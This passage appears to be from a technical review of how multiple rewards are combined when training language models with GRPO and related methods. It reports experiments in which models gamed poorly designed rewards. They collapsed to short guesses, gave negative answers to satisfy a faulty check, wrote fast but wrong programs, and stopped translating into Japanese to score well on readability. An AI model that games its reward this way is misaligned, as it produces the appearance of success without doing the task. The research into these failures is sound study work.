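The reward also did not guide the model towards shorter solutions. Cutting a correct solution from 480 tokens to 250 did not increase the reward, because both versions exceeded the 200-token limit. A bare guess always met the limit, and by the end of training it was right about a fifth of the time. Worked solutions could compete with guesses only once the model had learned to fit them within the limit.

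Results with two Llama models support this explanation. Li and colleagues gave them a limit of 128 tokens and easier problems, about half of which the models answered correctly before training. With the minimum as the reward, accuracy stayed between 55% and 62% because the models learned to reason within the limit. Accuracy with gating reached 66% on the smaller model and 63% on the larger one, and training on correctness alone reached 77% on both.

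Chance also affected the outcome. With pass-or-fail scores, the log-sigmoid rule is equivalent to the equal sum, because GRPO's standardization removes the difference in scale. Yet on the larger Llama model, the log-sigmoid run collapsed into guessing and the equal-sum run did not. Small differences between single runs are therefore weak evidence that one rule is better than another. Because the scores were pass-or-fail, the experiment also did not test how log-sigmoid curves perform on graded scores.

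Li and colleagues did not test a graded length score. If the score fell linearly from 1 at 200 tokens to 0 at 600, a correct answer would have a geometric mean of 0.87 at 300 tokens and 0.71 at 400, and a wrong answer would still have 0. They also did not test a looser limit on the Qwen models, or one that starts near 500 tokens and tightens as the model improves. The result is therefore evidence only against hard limits that the starting model hardly ever meets, not against composite desirability in general.

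The Lagrangian run shows how hard such a collapse is to reverse. It maximized correctness while requiring at least half of all responses to be short. Once nearly all responses were short, the multiplier on brevity fell to zero within about 20 updates. The model then trained on correctness alone, but it never went back to writing out solutions. Li and colleagues had put the requirement on brevity, the easy aspect. Girgis and colleagues instead required correctness and rewarded brevity, and their models did not sacrifice correctness in this way.

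Adding a KL penalty did not make the equal sum work either. With $\beta=0.01$ the model still collapsed, and with $\beta=1$ it barely changed from its starting point. Li and colleagues tried no value in between, and their other runs had no KL penalty.

### Gating as a milder product

Li and colleagues' gating rule for two aspects is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $R_P$ is correctness, $R_A$ is brevity and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. They used $\lambda=1$. In their two-strategy model, this rule leads GRPO to the careful strategy for any positive $\lambda$, as long as that strategy sometimes gives a correct but long answer.

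This rule is also a product of correctness and a length score, which is 1 for a short response and $1/(1+\lambda)$ for a long one. The rule that worked therefore differs from the composite desirability that failed only in the length score of a long response, which is 0.5 instead of 0.

The exact score for a long correct response matters little as long as it isn't zero. On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4, which lowers that score from 0.8 to 0.2. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. Under the minimum rule, which sets the score to zero, accuracy was 12.5%. A small positive score is enough because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. If a group contains only long correct answers and wrong ones, the correct answers get the same advantages whether they earn 0.2 or 1.

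A designer can therefore give wrong answers zero reward if the model is sometimes right, but should not give zero for missing a secondary target that the model can't yet reach. Using several strict gates together can cause the same problem again. Girgis and colleagues found that training on their driving benchmark's own score made the model worse, and they blamed the multiplication of several safety checks.

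The designer also has to choose which aspect serves as the gate. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each aspect alone and picking the one that moves it least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that the starting model almost never writes shortcuts such as bare guesses, so training that rewards shortcuts should move it further. Training on the secondary aspect moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as training on correctness, so the procedure always picked correctness. The procedure is unnecessary when the designer already knows that correctness comes first.

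Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a score reflects true quality. Their method also assumes one primary aspect, and they leave handling several to future work. This is a serious gap for a chatbot that has to be both correct and safe. Their proofs cover only two pass-or-fail aspects.

### Negative answers and fast programs

In another test, Li and colleagues replaced brevity with a requirement that the final answer be negative, though the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. This imitates a faulty check that rewards something unrelated to the task.

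| Reward | Pass@4, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gating | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights in the sum, almost every answer was negative. A weight of 0.1 on the faulty check did not harm the larger model but ruined the smaller one, so a weight that is safe at one model size may be unsafe at another.

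The minimum had the opposite pattern. It could give a reward only on the 5% of problems whose answer is negative, where it was equivalent to rewarding correctness. This small share of the data was enough for the smaller model to learn to solve problems. The larger model learned to give negative answers 76% of the time, which did not reduce its reward on the other problems because no answer to them could earn any.

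The collapse can also come late in training. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on the equal sum, its accuracy kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 4%, so a short trial would have missed the collapse.

Li and colleagues also trained the models to write programs that pass all their tests and run in under 60 milliseconds. They didn't test the minimum in this experiment. On Qwen3-4B, the equal sum lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459, because the model wrote fast programs that were wrong. Gating kept pass@4 at 0.595 and reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. Gating also sped up the smaller model's programs, but the share that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution was no higher than with correctness alone.

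### A case where the rule hardly mattered

*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a sum with a product under milder conditions. The method trains a model on problems without known answers. The model answers each question, rewords it and answers the new version. The method treats the answer that is common in both sets of responses as correct.

The reward for rewriting and solving a question was

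$$R=(1-w_fP_f)(1-w_dP_d)\,C,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer matches the presumed correct one and 0 otherwise. $P_f$ is a penalty for bad formatting, and $P_d$ is a penalty related to how much the rewriting changes the model's answers. The additive version was $C-w_fP_f-w_dP_d$, with the same weights. On medium-difficulty mathematics problems, the product learned slightly faster at first, and the two versions ended at about the same accuracy.

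The small difference is not surprising. With the usual weights of 0.1 and penalties no larger than 1, a correct answer gets a reward of at least 0.81 under the product and 0.80 under the sum, while a wrong answer never gets more than 0 under either. The rules differ only in how they rank wrong answers. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the equally weighted sum gave a short wrong answer as much reward as a long correct one.

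Self-Harmony also uses a conjunctive rule to choose the presumed answer. It scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two sets, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$. An answer with frequencies of 60% and 10% gets 0.17, while one with 30% in both gets 0.30, although the first has more votes in total. On identical sets of responses, the harmonic mean chose more accurate answers than the vote total early in training. The difference disappeared later, as the model became more consistent and both rules picked the same answers.

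### Standardizing each aspect separately

An aspect can also have too little influence on a sum because its scores vary less than those of the other aspects, as in Girgis and colleagues' driving tests. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same remedy, standardizing each aspect's scores before adding them.

The MO-GRPO paper tested its method on translation from English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readable Japanese. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained with MO-GRPO. The readability score was clearly flawed, and standardization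 helped by reducing its influence but did not correct the flaw.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to standardize each aspect separately. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail aspects. If one response fails both, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one aspect or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for passing both. GDPO then standardizes the totals across the whole batch, so adding aspects doesn't enlarge the updates. On difficult competition problems, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short.

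Neither method removes the advantage of an easy aspect. If no response in a group is correct, correctness contributes nothing to the update, and brevity alone decides it. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, MO-GRPO collapsed to nine-token guesses, as the other methods that sum rewards did, with a pass@4 of 0.217. Their theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but in simulations with $\rho=0.9$, the brief strategy won from a careful start whenever $\eta$ was below 0.18.

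Liu and colleagues noticed the same weakness. When one aspect was much easier than another, the model often pursued the easy one regardless of the weights. Models trained with the easier aspect gated on the harder one did better on the priority aspect than models trained with a larger weight on it. With the gate in place, changing the weights also had more of the intended effect.

### Moving weight away from satisfied aspects

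Gating requires a designer to rank the aspects. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights based on how each aspect is doing. In their mathematics runs, fixed equal weights had favored format and length at the expense of accuracy.

Their method tracks each aspect's recent average $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and latest change $\Delta_i$. With the default settings, it calculates

$$U_i=\log\!\left(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right)\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\log\!\left(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\right),$$

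where $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the $\mu_i$. The first factor is large for an aspect that lags behind the others, the second for one whose scores vary a lot, and the third for one that is stagnating or getting worse. The weights are proportional to $U_i$ and average 1.

Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% are short enough, and none of these rates is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.73 and the other two get 0.14 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer gets a reward of 0.27, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted gets 2.73. With equal weights, the wrong answer would get twice the reward of the correct one.

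The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Fixed, half the weight on accuracy | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Moving weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

Compared with equal weights, the moving weights raised accuracy by 23 points but lowered format compliance by about 24 points and length compliance by about 25. If all three aspects mattered equally, equal weights would be better, averaging 75 against 67. The losses were largest on the hardest test, where only 43% of responses had the right format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so the model often reached the 3,000-token limit before finishing.

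They attribute the gain to adjusting the weights during training. But the only other fixed weights they tried put half the total on accuracy, while the adjusted weights can put over 90% on it. Fixed weights that strongly favour accuracy might have done as well, at least for this model.

The training algorithm also affected accuracy. With equal fixed weights, accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO. Moving weights raised it to 57.2% under GDPO and 57.8% under PPO. Much of the accuracy loss from equal weights therefore depended on using GRPO.

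Moving the weights does not have to lower scores on the easier aspects. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer questions with citations, correctness rose from 37.4 with fixed weights to 65.7 with moving weights, and citation quality rose from 81.0 to 85.4. On general instructions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to improve together, the gain was only about half a point.

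Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler formula. They standardize each aspect separately, as GDPO does, and multiply its weight by

$$(1-s_i)^\gamma,$$

where $s_i$ is the aspect's average score on a scale from its minimum to its maximum, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weight falls. With $\gamma=0.75$, an aspect that averages 0.95 gets about a seventh of the weight of one that averages 0.3.

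This reweighting gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests. In 10 of the 15, more responses exceeded the length budget than with GDPO, though never more than 1.7% of responses. Each result comes from a single training run. In a separate test with two or three runs per method, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to be correct and brief.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
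|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Weights based on score variability | 47.4% | 855 |
| Weights based on remaining room | 49.9% | 856 |

The comparison with GRPO is the most informative because accuracy was 17 points higher and responses were about equally long, so longer answers can't explain the gain. Length may explain part of the lead over GDPO. The lead over weights based on score variability is only 2.5 points, and accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs of each method.

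The formula assumes that an aspect with a low average can be improved. If the model cannot improve it, because the check is faulty or the requirement is impossible, the aspect keeps a high weight indefinitely. In Li and colleagues' negative-answer test, for example, a model that answered honestly would average about 0.05 on the faulty check, so the check would keep nearly its full weight. The formula also doesn't require a satisfied aspect to stay satisfied, and it raises the aspect's weight again only after the average has fallen.
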